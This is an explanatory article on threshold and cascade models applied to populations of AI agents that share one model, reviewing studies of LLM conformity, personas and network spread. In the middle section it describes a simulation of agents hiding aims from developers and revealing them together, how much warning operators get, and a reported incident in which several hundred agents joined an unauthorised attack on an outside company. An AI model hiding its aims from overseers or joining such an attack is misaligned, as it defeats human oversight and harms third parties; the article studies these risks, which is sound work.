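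The estimated exponents were 0.71 ± 0.11 for births, 0.62 ± 0.07 for phones and 0.64 ± 0.07 for applause, all closer to 2/3 than to 1. Applause ended either gradually or abruptly. One recording faded over more than ten seconds, while in the most abrupt case an audience of about 1,000 stopped so quickly that the room's echo masked how long it took. Michard and Bouchaud regarded such abrupt endings as strong support for the model, which predicts them when imitation is strong.

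The three matching exponents are weaker evidence than they appear. Michard and Bouchaud put the error in each height or width at about 20 percent, comparable to the scatter of their points. Random error in w tends to flatten a fitted line, so noise may account for part of the gap between 1 and 2/3. The phone estimate uses data from only five countries. The comparison also assumes that outside pressure changed at a similar speed everywhere, but phone prices, for instance, may have fallen faster in some countries than in others. Michard and Bouchaud also tried American crime statistics, but the changes were too uniform across states to allow a test.

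They conceded that none of the three examples was very impressive on its own, and relied on the agreement among them. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007), a review of the field, called for more data. Five years later Bouchaud added an estimate of 0.55 ± 0.16 from soap sales at a Swiss online supermarket, but it is too imprecise to settle much. He thought a clear test would need records detailed enough to show individual avalanches and their sizes.

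### Thresholds that move together between episodes

Bouchaud notes that researchers have repeatedly struggled to separate imitation from the effects of shared information or a shared cultural bias. Agents that share a model make this harder, because the model may lead them all to read an event the same way.

To see how much a shared reaction can do alone, suppose that agents do not influence one another at all. Call each occasion on which they face a decision an episode, and write an agent's threshold in that episode as

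T = μ + s(√ρ·M + √(1−ρ)·ε).

Here μ is the average threshold over many episodes, and s is the standard deviation of one agent's threshold from episode to episode. M and ε are random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. M is the same for every agent in an episode and could represent a news report that the shared model gives too much weight. Each agent has its own ε, which could represent the documents it has just read. The square roots keep each threshold's standard deviation at s whatever the value of ρ, and they make ρ the correlation between any two agents' thresholds.

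Without peer influence, only agents with thresholds of zero or lower act. Set μ to 1.28 times s, so that each agent acts in 10 percent of episodes. For a given M, the share of a large population that acts is

Φ((−1.28 − √ρ·M) / √(1−ρ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. This share exceeds one half whenever M is below −1.28/√ρ, so more than half of the agents act together with probability Φ(−1.28/√ρ).

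| Correlation ρ | Episodes in which more than half act | Episodes in which fewer than 1% act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | practically none | practically none |
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 8.8% | 72% |

Each agent acts 10 percent of the time in every row, so a developer who tested agents one by one would find no difference between the rows. But a majority acts together about once in 480 episodes at ρ = 0.2 and about once in 11 at ρ = 0.9. If the action is an error, these joint errors are common-cause failures, so isolating the agents from one another would not prevent them.

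At ρ = 0.9, outcomes also begin to look all-or-nothing, since almost nobody acts in most episodes and a majority acts in a few. A cascade can be more extreme, because here more than 90 percent of the agents act in only 3.8 percent of episodes. The exact figures depend on the normal distribution. A flaw in a shared model could easily be rarer and more severe, having no effect on most inputs but making every agent respond to a few in the same wrong way.

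### What one episode cannot show

A researcher who measures many agents' thresholds in a single episode learns σ but not ρ. M is the same for all of them, so it moves their average without affecting the differences between them. The spread within the episode is

σ = s√(1−ρ),

and different pairs of s and ρ give the same result. A σ of 0.10 could come from agents with s = 0.10 and ρ = 0, whose average threshold is the same in every episode. It could equally come from agents with s = 0.20 and ρ = 0.75, whose average threshold moves up and down from one episode to the next with a standard deviation of 0.17. Testing 10,000 agents on the same day would measure σ precisely, but it would supply only one value of M. To estimate ρ, the researcher has to follow the agents through many different episodes and see whether their thresholds rise and fall together.

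Lasting differences between agents can hide the correlation further. If one agent's persona always makes it more cautious than another, their thresholds will be far apart in every episode, yet a misleading report can still lower both at once. Giving agents varied personas may therefore increase σ without reducing ρ.

The difference matters most when agents also influence one another. Suppose the average threshold is 0.40 and σ is 0.10 within every episode, and there is no seed. If ρ is 0, practically nobody acts. If ρ is 0.75, the average threshold falls to 0.214 or lower in about 14 percent of episodes, and at that level the earlier table shows a jump to full participation. With the same swings but no peer influence, more than half of the agents would act in only about 1 percent of episodes, because the average threshold would have to fall below zero.

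A common shift can prepare a population for a cascade even if it moves few agents directly. At the jump, only 1.6 percent of the agents have thresholds of zero or below and so act without waiting for others. The rest act because others do, though the shared news made them ready to follow. An investigator who looked only at the agents' messages to each other would find a real cascade and could miss its common cause.

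### How much warning there is

The economist Timur Kuran proposed a threshold theory of revolutions in 1989 to explain why governments fail to see them coming. In a repressive state, people who oppose the government pretend to support it, which Kuran calls preference falsification. Speaking out becomes less risky as more people do it, so each person has a threshold for joining in, and a small event can start a cascade. Before a cascade starts, public behaviour looks the same whether a revolt is close or very unlikely.

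*Would we see it coming?* (LessWrong, August 2026) applied the theory to AI agents that hide aims their developers would not want. It simulated 100 agents, each of which reveals its aims once the number of others that seem to have done so reaches its threshold. The thresholds came from a normal distribution with a mean of 45. The post defined the warning window as the number of rounds between 5 percent and 95 percent participation, when someone watching the total could see the change under way.

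The window shrank as the thresholds converged, and the post concludes that it reaches zero when all thresholds are the same. There are then no first movers for the others to follow. Every agent responds to the initial disturbance and nothing spreads from one agent to another, so the event is a common-cause failure rather than a cascade.

The simulation measures how fast agents join once something has set them off, not how easily they are set off. In the post's technical appendix, *Model and figures for "Would We See It Coming?"* (SophiaHatzPCR, 2026), the initial push varied by population and was large enough to reach the most easily moved tenth of the agents. For identical agents the push was 45, as if 45 of the 100 had already revealed themselves, while for the most varied population it was about 6. According to the appendix, a small fixed push would have left the identical agents unmoved.

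The published code also gives identical agents a window of about one round. The code adds some randomness to each decision, so about half of the agents reveal their aims in the first round and the rest in the next. With exact thresholds, the window would be zero. The practical conclusion is almost the same, since one round would give an operator hardly any time to respond.

The amount of warning also depends on how quickly agents learn what the others are doing. In a varied population, the warning window lasted about a hundred rounds when agents learned slowly, but only a handful when they learned at once. The post suggests that an operator could gain time by tracking individual agents as quickly as they observe one another, because the operator would then see the first movers before the total had risen much.

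All of these results come from a simulation, with no data on real agents. The post acknowledges that nobody has shown that AI agents hide such aims and reveal them when others do. *The Hugging Face cascade*, published by the same author in September 2026, compares the simulation with a real incident. Several hundred agents, most running the same model, had joined an unauthorised attack on an outside company. Participation rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent of a core group in roughly ten hours. In the simulation, the same rise took about 20 minutes with identical thresholds and 13 hours with widely spread ones.

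The slow rise shows that sharing a model did not make the agents all join at once, but it is weak evidence for the author's conclusion that they could not have had identical thresholds. The comparison uses only two published levels of participation and assumes that one round of the simulation lasts seven minutes. The agents also had no running count of how many others had joined, and they had to find messages, work out methods and organise themselves. These delays could have spread the rise over several hours even if every agent had been equally willing to follow.

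## Do agents that run the same model have the same threshold?

The attack on the outside company did not reveal its agents' thresholds. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) measured thresholds directly by giving two small language models the same decision and changing only the number of others who had already acted. It found that a single model can have almost any threshold, depending on how its instructions describe it and its peers.

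### From output scores to a threshold

Each agent in the experiment received a persona, a claim, such as that it will be 22°C in Boston tomorrow, and the information that some number k of its ten peers had accepted the claim while the others had given no opinion. The agent had to answer with one word, ADOPT or DECLINE. Banerjee and Moghaddas chose forecasts because a model can't recall the answer from its training and has no moral reason to favour one forecast over another. They could also make a forecast less believable just by changing the temperature.

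Before a language model produces a word, it gives every candidate a numerical score, known as a logit. Banerjee and Moghaddas read the scores for the opening fragments of the two permitted words and turned the difference into a probability:

p(k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score for ADOPT − score for DECLINE))).

Equal scores give ADOPT a probability of 50 percent. The probability is 88 percent if ADOPT leads by 2 and 12 percent if DECLINE leads by 2. This method needs only one run of the model for each value of k, whereas estimating the probability by counting answers would take many.

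Repeating the measurement for every k from 0 to 10 produces a response curve, which shows the probability that an agent acts when k others have acted. The threshold is the number of peers at which the curve crosses 50 percent. If the probability is 40 percent with three peers and 60 percent with four, the threshold is 3.5. Banerjee and Moghaddas recorded 0 when the probability was already above half with no peers. They recorded 11 when it was still below half with all ten, so a recorded threshold of 11 means only that ten peers were not enough.

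The measured curves were S-shaped, so the threshold is the middle of a gradual change. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that agents with a smooth curve are equivalent to a population whose thresholds are spread over many levels, so chance alone can make identical copies act at different times.

### What moved the threshold

With the main model, Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-3B, an agent needed three endorsements to accept a plausible forecast when its peers were professional meteorologists, but 9.4 when they were people known for spreading rumours. It also needed more endorsements to accept a forecast of 22°C if its instructions said that Boston was having a heat wave or a cold snap.

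The second model, Mistral-7B, had thresholds of 2.1 peers for a forecast of 22°C, 5.2 for 35°C and 9.9 for 45°C. Changing one statement about the source's track record moved the model's threshold by up to 8.9 peers.

Personas made the largest difference. Qwen agents with a credulous persona adopted both believable and unbelievable forecasts after a single peer had. Agents with a hardened or sceptical persona never adopted a forecast, even when all ten peers had. Agents with a trusting persona fell in between. All of these agents used the same trained parameters, so agents that run the same model can have different thresholds.

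However, the personas contained fairly direct instructions on how to treat peers. The hardened persona's instructions included the words "peer opinion barely affects you". The trusting persona's instructions described it as tending to accept a claim once enough trusted peers have, unless the claim is clearly false, which comes close to stating the threshold rule. The experiment shows that a developer can set a threshold in words, but not how much the thresholds of an auditor and a salesperson would differ if their prompts were ordinary job descriptions. If a developer writes nothing about peers, an agent relies on the model's default behaviour, which is the same for every agent on that model.

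### Different thresholds that move together

Banerjee and Moghaddas also measured all 27 combinations of three claims, three sources and three personas. They then tried to predict each threshold with a simple sum:

threshold = overall average + claim effect + source effect + persona effect.

For Qwen, this accounted for 92 percent of the variation among the 27 thresholds. In a second test, they put the thresholds in a table with one row for each claim and one column for each pairing of source and persona. After they subtracted each row's average, a single pattern across the columns accounted for 98 percent of the remaining variation. They concluded that claim, source and persona all act along one dimension, how well a new claim fits what the agent already believes, which they call coherence.

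If the effects of persona and plausibility are additive, a more plausible claim lowers every agent's threshold by the same number of peers. Suppose three agents with different personas have thresholds of 4, 6 and 8 peers for a doubtful claim. If a more plausible version lowers each threshold by three, the thresholds become 1, 3 and 5, and the differences between the personas stay the same.

Banerjee and Moghaddas do not draw this conclusion, and their persona results limit how far it applies. In the main experiment, only the trusting persona's threshold changed with the claim's plausibility. The credulous agents followed one peer whatever the claim, and the hardened and sceptical agents followed nobody. The trusting persona may have been the exception partly because it was instructed to reject clearly false claims.

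The high percentages for Qwen are consistent with a shift that affects only agents in the middle of the range, because differences between personas can dominate the total variation. If one persona had a threshold of 11 for all three claims, another had a threshold of 1 for all three, and a third had thresholds of 3, 5 and 8, plausibility would change only the third persona's threshold. The sum would still account for about 95 percent of the variation, and so would a single pattern across the table.

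Mistral's results point to a wider shift in one respect, since even its credulous agents needed more support for an implausible claim. But its thresholds fitted the sum less well, at 80 percent, because more of them were at one extreme or the other. Results from both models tentatively suggest that a more plausible claim lowers the thresholds of persuadable agents together, but does not move the agents that never adopt.

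Other experiments also suggest that thresholds depend heavily on what is being decided. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) used measurements of single agents to predict what groups would conclude. The prediction failed for one model because the threshold measured on one set of claims did not hold for another. It worked once it used a threshold measured separately for each claim.

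*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) found a similar dependence across 23 models with public parameters. Each model answered a question alone, then again after reading that its peers had chosen a particular wrong answer. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, one wrong peer reversed 11.2 percent of a model's correct answers, and a unanimous group of four reversed 22.8 percent. The models gave up fewer correct answers in subjects where they were more accurate, with a correlation of −0.92 across the test's 57 subjects.

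A difficult subject thus made models from many developers easier to sway. The 23 models also ran in a mode that always selects the highest-scoring word. In that mode, a hundred copies of one model that read the same question and the same peer answers should all give in to their peers or all keep their own answer, apart from small numerical differences in the computation. Their shared response would still vary from question to question.

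### Thirty agents with one response curve

Banerjee and Moghaddas then let 30 agents influence one another on a network in which a few agents had many connections and most had few. They made 15 percent of the agents believers at the start. At each step, an undecided agent calculated the share of its neighbours that believed the claim and expressed it as a number out of ten. A fresh run of the model then gave the probability that the agent would adopt the claim. They ran 20 simulations of 15 steps at each of seven temperatures.

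Believable forecasts spread through the whole population, while unbelievable ones reached only a minority. Near the line between believable and unbelievable, the same forecast reached most of the agents in some runs and few in others, even under the same conditions. This resembles the all-or-nothing outcomes of the threshold models, but here the response curve came from a real language model.

No reported run mixed personas. In the experiments on spread, every undecided agent had the same response curve, so the agents differed only in their place in the network and in the random draws that decided each answer. The simulation shows that agents with a single response curve can end up almost anywhere between two very different outcomes, depending on chance. It had no varied population for comparison, so it cannot show whether a wider range of thresholds would have made the split between outcomes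 milder or a cascade easier to start.

The agents also had several opportunities to adopt. An agent with a 10 percent chance at each step has a 79 percent chance of adopting within 15 steps, even if the number of believers around it never changes. A belief can therefore spread among agents that all have fewer believing neighbours than their measured threshold. For the same reason, some of the partial outcomes could become full ones in a longer run.

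In another test, each agent had about six neighbours and the forecast was 36°C, close to the dividing line. On average, the belief reached 67 percent of the agents on a network where neighbours tend to be connected to each other, and 43 percent on a random network with the same number of connections. An agent that needs several believing neighbours is more likely to have them when the belief spreads within a close group than when the early believers are scattered across a random network.

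In the last experiment, agents could give up a belief. Banerjee and Moghaddas measured a second response curve, for agents that already believed a claim and chose between MAINTAIN and ABANDON. They made some agents permanent believers, raised their share in stages from zero to 40 percent and then lowered it again. Once the whole population believed the claim, it kept believing it even when no permanent believers were left. The permanent believers are the only agents in any of these runs that behaved differently from the rest, and they serve to seed the belief, not to represent agents with a different threshold.

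This hysteresis is stronger than in Bouchaud's model, where each agent starts and stops at the same threshold. Here, agents dropped a claim much less readily than they accepted one. The wording of the question may explain part of this difference, because it opened by telling the agent that it currently believed the claim. The simulation also contained nothing that contradicted the forecast, so the experiment did not test how agents would respond if an operator gave them new evidence as well as removing the source of pressure.

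Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B are 2024 models with about three and seven billion parameters, respectively. The models behind leading agent products are almost certainly far larger. In these tests the agents answered in one word without reasoning first, and they faced no penalty for a wrong answer. Banerjee and Moghaddas got similar results with predictions of commuting times, but they warn that factual or moral claims may behave differently.

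### How much variety personas provide

A developer who wanted a wide spread of thresholds could give each agent a different persona. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how varied such a population is. They wrote 1,144 personas with up to 26 attributes each, including age, country, political views and hobbies, and had eight models answer a 44-question personality test in character. They compared the answers with those of 2,058 people in the United States.

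The simulated populations were less varied than the human one in several ways, which Xiao and colleagues call persona collapse. They first measured coverage, the share of human respondents who had at least one simulated persona with similar answers. It ranged from 6 to 80 percent. They also estimated how many independent dimensions the answers varied along. The human figure was 14.4, and seven of the eight models scored between 4.6 and 7.3. The eighth scored 22.3 but had only 6 percent coverage, so its answers varied along more dimensions than people's answers did but rarely resembled them.

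When Xiao and colleagues increased the number of personas from 50 to 1,100, the models improved little on either measure. Training a model specifically for role-play made its population narrower in the two cases they examined. When the models introduced themselves in character, 89 percent of the introductions mentioned the persona's gender but only 23 percent mentioned its social class. An attribute in the instructions may therefore have little effect on what the agent does.

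The models also rated 131 moral dilemmas on a five-point scale, which is somewhat closer to the decisions a working agent makes. With Qwen3-4B, all 1,144 personas gave the same rating to 17 of the dilemmas. A persona's political views explained no more than 0.5 percent of the variation in any model's ratings. But collapse on one task did not predict collapse on another. One role-play model chose the middle option for 83.7 percent of the personality questions, yet used the widest range of answers on the moral dilemmas.

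Models that followed their personas closely exaggerated the differences between them. Some personas specified a high or low level of a trait such as extraversion. In every model that followed these levels well, the high and low groups' scores were more than six standard deviations apart, and with Qwen3-32B the gap was 13.7. Psychologists already describe a gap of two as huge. That comparison is a little unfair, since a person told to act like an extravert would probably exaggerate too. It still shows that models following their personas closely tend to produce groups at the two ends of a scale, with few agents in between.

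None of these tasks told the models what others had chosen, so Xiao and colleagues did not measure thresholds. If thresholds follow the same pattern, a long list of personas would produce a few clumps of similar thresholds. The standard deviation could be large even with hardly any agents between the clumps. Each clump would behave almost like a set of identical agents, so the population would respond in steps, as the earlier one with thresholds of 10 and 80 percent did. Banerjee and Moghaddas's four personas were already arranged this way, with two that never adopted, one that adopted at once and one in between.

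Xiao and colleagues tested no GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Most of the models they tested were small, but collapse was at least as severe in the larger Qwen models as in the smaller ones.

### Models that follow the majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, tested how strongly different models follow a majority, using agents without distinct personas. The work has since appeared in *Science Advances*, according to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*. In each simulation, all the agents ran on the same model and started evenly divided between two meaningless options, such as the letters k and z. One agent at a time read a list of every other agent's choice and then made its own.

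If a share x of the group supports the first option, let m = 2x − 1, so that m is 0 when the group is evenly split and 1 when it is unanimous. For nine of the ten models, the probability of choosing the first option closely followed

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where tanh is a standard S-shaped function and β is the majority force, the strength of the pull towards the majority. Suppose 60 percent of the group supports the first option. With β at 1, the next agent chooses it with a probability of 60 percent. With β at 3.75, the value that reproduced how quickly groups of GPT-4 Turbo agents agreed, the probability is 82 percent.

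The curve crosses 50 percent when the group is evenly split, whatever the value of β. All these agents therefore have a threshold of one half by Banerjee and Moghaddas's definition, and the models differ only in how sharply they respond around it. They share this threshold because De Marzo and colleagues, who wanted to study imitation alone, randomly swapped the names of the options to cancel any preference a model had for one of them.

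Swapping the option names was meant to cancel a preference that matters for shared thresholds. When the options were "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" so strongly that swapping the names no longer produced the usual curve. Real decisions nearly always have unequal options, such as selling an asset or keeping it. A preference built into the model would move the threshold away from one half in the same direction for every agent that runs on it.

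The experiment also shows that agents running the same model do not always act together. In groups of 50, agents running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while those running Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. In theory, a group starts to lean towards one option when β exceeds 1, but it reaches full agreement quickly only when β exceeds roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size. That is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

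Larger groups need a stronger majority force, yet for most models the measured force weakened as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that full agreement becomes impractical beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of up to 1,000. The same models showed no comparable decline on plain counting tasks, which suggests that the force does not weaken simply because models lose count in a long list.

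All ten models date from 2023 or 2024. The limit rose with a model's general ability, so current models may well agree in larger groups. But an agent probably copies others more readily when swapping one meaningless letter for another than when making a payment, so the group sizes are a poor guide to how far a costly action would spread.

### What is known about the newest models

Nobody appears to have published threshold measurements for the leading models of 2026 under different personas. The closest data come from *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026), which tested two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model chose a word to fill the blank in a sentence, 100 times alone and then 100 times after reading that one, two, five or ten other participants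 had all chosen a word that it had chosen less often.

When the model sometimes produced that word unprompted, the word's share of the answers rose by an average of 22 percentage points with one participant and 49 with ten. The increase with ten participants ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the word had a very different meaning, its share hardly changed.

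Rajasekaran and Vasileiou did not calculate thresholds, but their detailed results allow a rough estimate. The table applies the 50 percent rule to five questions that GPT-6 Sol answered. When the model answered these questions alone, it never chose the other participants' word.

| GPT-6 Sol's usual word | Word the others chose | Share following 1, 2, 5 and 10 others | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
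| breathtaking | spectacular | 9%, 99%, 100%, 98% | 1.5 |
| dread | anxiety | 22%, 66%, 96%, 68% | 1.6 |
| composed | collected | 0%, 13%, 60%, 10% | 4.4, but see below |
| corroded | decayed | 9%, 21%, 41%, 68% | 6.7 |
| empty | bare | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | none up to 10 |

The estimates are rough because there are only four group sizes, but the thresholds clearly differ a lot between questions that look similar. The model had no persona and each answer came from a new conversation, so every copy of GPT-6 Sol given the same question would start from the same response curve. The variation in the table is between episodes, not agents, so it contributes to the correlation ρ but does not widen the spread σ.

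A single threshold also cannot describe how GPT-6 Sol answered the question about "composed" and "collected". Granovetter's rule assumes that more participants never make an agent less willing to act, but GPT-6 Sol followed five participants 60 percent of the time and ten participants only 10 percent of the time. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports another exception. Twelve models faced seven peers who gave a wrong answer, and then one of the seven gave the right answer instead. Five of the models followed the wrong majority more often when it had six members than when it had seven.

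Evidence is also mixed on whether the source of the pressure matters. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), eight models followed a stated norm in 80 to 88 percent of cases on average, whether the norm came from a few people's casual remarks or from an order from senior management. Banerjee and Moghaddas's agents, by contrast, needed about three times as many rumour-spreaders as experts. If a few casual remarks are usually enough, many agents have very low thresholds.

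The default threshold also differs sharply between models. In Hussain and Nielbo's study, models facing a unanimous wrong group reversed between 1.8 and 83.7 percent of their correct answers on general knowledge, depending on the model. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), 8 percent of agents running Qwen3.5-4B gave in to their peers, compared with 90 percent of those running a Llama model. A provider that replaces the model behind thousands of agents could therefore change all their default thresholds on the same day, even if their owners don't change their personas.

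## Do random sampling and different contexts spread thresholds out again?

Copies of one model with the same instructions often answer the same question differently, partly because the software usually picks each word at random, using probabilities that the model supplies. Their answers also differ because working agents seldom read exactly the same text. Each has its own neighbours, documents and history. Random sampling and different contexts could each restore some of the variety that agents lose by sharing a model.

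### What temperature does to a threshold

A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of words is. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the choice as a weighted random draw, which at a temperature of zero should always produce the most likely word. Banerjee and Moghaddas's formula for the probability of ADOPT is for a temperature of 1. At a temperature of τ, it becomes

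p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/τ)),

where d is the lead of ADOPT's score over DECLINE's. If ADOPT leads by 1, its probability is 73 percent at a temperature of 1, 97 percent at 0.3 and over 99.99 percent at 0.1. If the scores are equal, it is 50 percent at every temperature above zero. A lower temperature therefore leaves the threshold where it was and makes the response curve steeper around it.

For agents that decide only once, this randomness has the same effect as a spread of thresholds. Suppose each agent has ten peers, and the logit for ADOPT is 4 below the alternative's when no peers have adopted but gains 1 on it with each peer that does. A large group of identical copies then responds like a population whose thresholds average four peers, with a standard deviation of 1.8 peers at temperature 1. As a fraction of the ten peers, that standard deviation is a σ of 0.18. At temperature 0.3, σ falls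 to 0.054.

### The same model in different positions

Most agents in a network face a decision more than once, and some have many more neighbours than others. Baumann and Starnini (2026) studied both effects in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, using mistral:7b, a small model with public parameters, at a temperature of 0.3. They placed 1,000 agents on a network and told each to act as a social media user who tries to maximise engagement. The agents decided whether to share one of four political posts: migration must be limited, migration must be stopped, the police should be defunded, or everybody should have the right to own a gun.

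A randomly chosen group of agents, the seed, shared the post first. Every other agent learned how many of its neighbours had shared it and answered YES or NO to sharing it too. An agent that declined could decide again whenever more of its neighbours shared, with no record of its earlier answer. Agents could not undo a share. For each combination of post and network, Baumann and Starnini ran 100 cascades at each of up to 12 seed sizes.

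They also measured single agents. For each post, they asked the model 200 times how it would respond if a given number of its neighbours shared the post, and repeated this for totals of up to 155 neighbours, which took about two million queries per post. When 2 of an agent's 10 neighbours shared the post, the agent shared it with a probability of at most 0.01. When 20 of 100 did, which is the same proportion, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post.

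Agents with more neighbours needed more of them to share, but a smaller fraction. The probability that an agent shared reached one half at about 6 or 7 neighbours out of 20, 9 to 15 out of 50, and 12 to 18 out of 152. Identical copies can therefore have quite different thresholds just because they have different numbers of neighbours. This conflicts with an assumption in Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal's analysis that an agent's threshold is unrelated to how many neighbours it has.

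Baumann and Starnini counted a cascade as global when it reached half of the agents. The table gives the smallest seed that caused one on three kinds of network. Two are random networks, one with an average of two neighbours per agent and the other with five. On the third, most agents have three to five neighbours and a few hubs have very many.

| Post | Two neighbours on average | Five neighbours on average | Network with hubs |
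|---|---|---|---|
| Limit migration | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Stop migration | none up to 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| Defund the police | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Right to own a gun | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

These values come from a mathematical theory that uses the measured probabilities, and simulations with live agents gave similar ones. On the network with hubs, for example, the live agents needed seeds of between 5.6 and 14.7 percent. On the sparsest network, the first three posts spread gradually as the seed grew, so their values there don't mark a sudden jump. The gun post jumped from a seed of 1.6 percent of the agents to 73 percent. An agent with three neighbours shared it with a probability of 0.82 after just one of them had, compared with 0.23 or less for the other posts.

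So the same model with the same instructions produced gradual growth in some cases and a jump in others. But the evidence comes from one small model, one prompt and four posts, and Baumann and Starnini did not test whether rewording the gun post would change its result.

### Why an average agent gives the wrong forecast

Applying one average response curve to every agent can misstate the thresholds of most of them. Baumann and Starnini tried this by averaging the curves for all the numbers of neighbours that occurred in a network. Each number of neighbours counted once, so on the network with hubs, agents with ten or more neighbours made up 11 percent of the population but 94 percent of the weight in the average. For the post about limiting migration, the average curve crossed one half when 20 percent of neighbours had shared it, but agents with three to five neighbours, who made up most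 of the network, needed between 37 and 46 percent.

The average therefore made the typical agent seem much easier to persuade than it was. It predicted that a seed of 1 percent or less would set off the whole network with hubs, but the true figure was between 4 and 13 percent. For the gun post on the sparsest network, the forecast erred in the opposite direction and missed the global cascade. The average curve gave a probability of 0.45 when a third of the neighbours had shared, well below the 0.82 that mattered there.

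Weighting each curve by how many agents it described reduced the error but did not remove it. Using a single curve from one large group did worse. When Baumann and Starnini applied the curve for 155 neighbours by share of neighbours, every network tipped at the smallest seed they tried, 0.5 percent, but when they applied it by number of neighbours, the post hardly spread. The averaging error disappeared only when all agents had the same number of neighbours, and it grew as those numbers became more unequal.

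This is a reason to be cautious about Banerjee and Moghaddas's simulation of 30 agents, which converted each agent's neighbours into a number out of ten. If their models respond to the number of neighbours as well as the share, the simulation gave its best-connected agents the wrong thresholds.

The effect of group size probably depends on how the agents learn what others think. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues showed agents a full list of the others' opinions instead of a count. As the group grew from 20 to 500, the models' own preferences tended to weaken, which moves the threshold towards one half. The pull of the majority stayed level or rose slightly, whereas De Marzo and colleagues had found in 2024 that it weakened with group size for most models. In Baumann and Starnini's networks, the threshold fell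 to about one tenth for the largest hubs. A threshold measured at one group size is therefore a poor guide to the threshold at another.

### A hidden threshold for each agent

Baumann and Starnini's agents answer at random, while Granovetter's people follow a fixed rule. The two descriptions are nevertheless equivalent under certain conditions. Let f(j) be the probability that an agent acts when its jth neighbour has acted, given that it has not acted already. To be still holding out after m neighbours have acted, it must have declined m times in a row. The probability that it has acted by then is therefore

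F_eff(m) = 1 − (1 − f(1)) × (1 − f(2)) × … × (1 − f(m)).

If f is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the first three neighbours, the agent declines all three times with probability 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.252, so it has acted with probability 0.748.

| Neighbours that have acted | Probability of acting when asked | Probability of having acted by then | Agents with exactly this hidden threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 10% |
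| 2 | 0.3 | 0.370 | 27% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.748 | 37.8% |

The last column comes from subtracting each probability of having acted from the next. The remaining 25.2 percent of agents have a threshold above three.

The probabilities are the same if each agent instead draws one of these thresholds at the start and then follows it exactly. When the second neighbour acts, 90 percent of agents are still waiting, and the 27 percent with a threshold of two act. That is 0.27/0.9 = 0.3 of those still waiting. For the third neighbour, the fraction is 0.378/0.63 = 0.6. An observer could not tell the random agents from agents with fixed thresholds by watching when they act.

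One consequence is that the order in which agents act does not affect who has acted by the end. Another is that F_eff never falls, even if agents sometimes become less willing to act when more others do, because an extra chance to act cannot undo an earlier decision. GPT-6 Sol became less willing in this way in one of Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's questions, as did some of Baumann and Starnini's well-connected agents.

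The equivalence requires that each answer be an independent draw, that the agent get one chance for each additional neighbour, and that it be unable to reverse its action. Baumann and Starnini built their simulation to meet these conditions. They also replaced the live model with random draws from the measured probabilities and got nearly the same cascades, though the posts on defunding the police and limiting migration spread slightly earlier with live agents. The close match is not very surprising, because the prompt contained only the post and the two numbers they had measured. An agent that remembers its refusals or reads its neighbours' arguments could easily behave differently from the formula.

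Sampling therefore spreads out the thresholds of identical agents, including towards the low end. In the example, an agent will probably decline until its third neighbour acts, but one agent in ten acts as soon as one neighbour has. These chance early movers help a cascade start from a small seed, as the occasional errors did in Macy and Evtushenko's simulations.

### Why a large random population can still tip

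If 1,000 agents each act with an independent probability of 30 percent, about 300 of them act, and the total is between 271 and 329 in roughly 95 percent of cases. The total varies little even though chance strongly affects what each agent does. Whether the population tips then depends on how steeply each agent's probability of acting rises as others act.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues tested this with groups of 50 agents, each group running one of nine models at a temperature of 0.2. The agents chose between pairs of opinions, had no memory and could change their minds whenever the simulation asked them again. If a share x of the group held the first opinion, an agent's probability of choosing it closely followed

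P(x) = ½[1 + tanh(β(2x − 1 + h))],

where β is the majority force from De Marzo's earlier work and h is the model's own preference for the first opinion. The curve crosses one half at x = (1 − h)/2, which is the threshold. Its slope there is exactly β, so a jump requires β to exceed 1, which is the same slope condition as for fixed thresholds. The curve also matches a population with a threshold spread of 0.45/β. The β of 3.75 that fitted GPT-4 Turbo in the earlier experiments corresponds to a σ of only 0.12.

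A strong preference can still prevent the group from settling on the opposite view. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues showed that it can settle on either opinion only if h lies between −h_c and h_c, where

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β).

For β = 2 this gives 0.27, so the threshold must lie between about 37 and 63 percent. For β = 3 the range widens to 28–72 percent. More than 60 percent of the 100 opinion pairs met the condition for Google's Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30 percent for GPT-5 mini.

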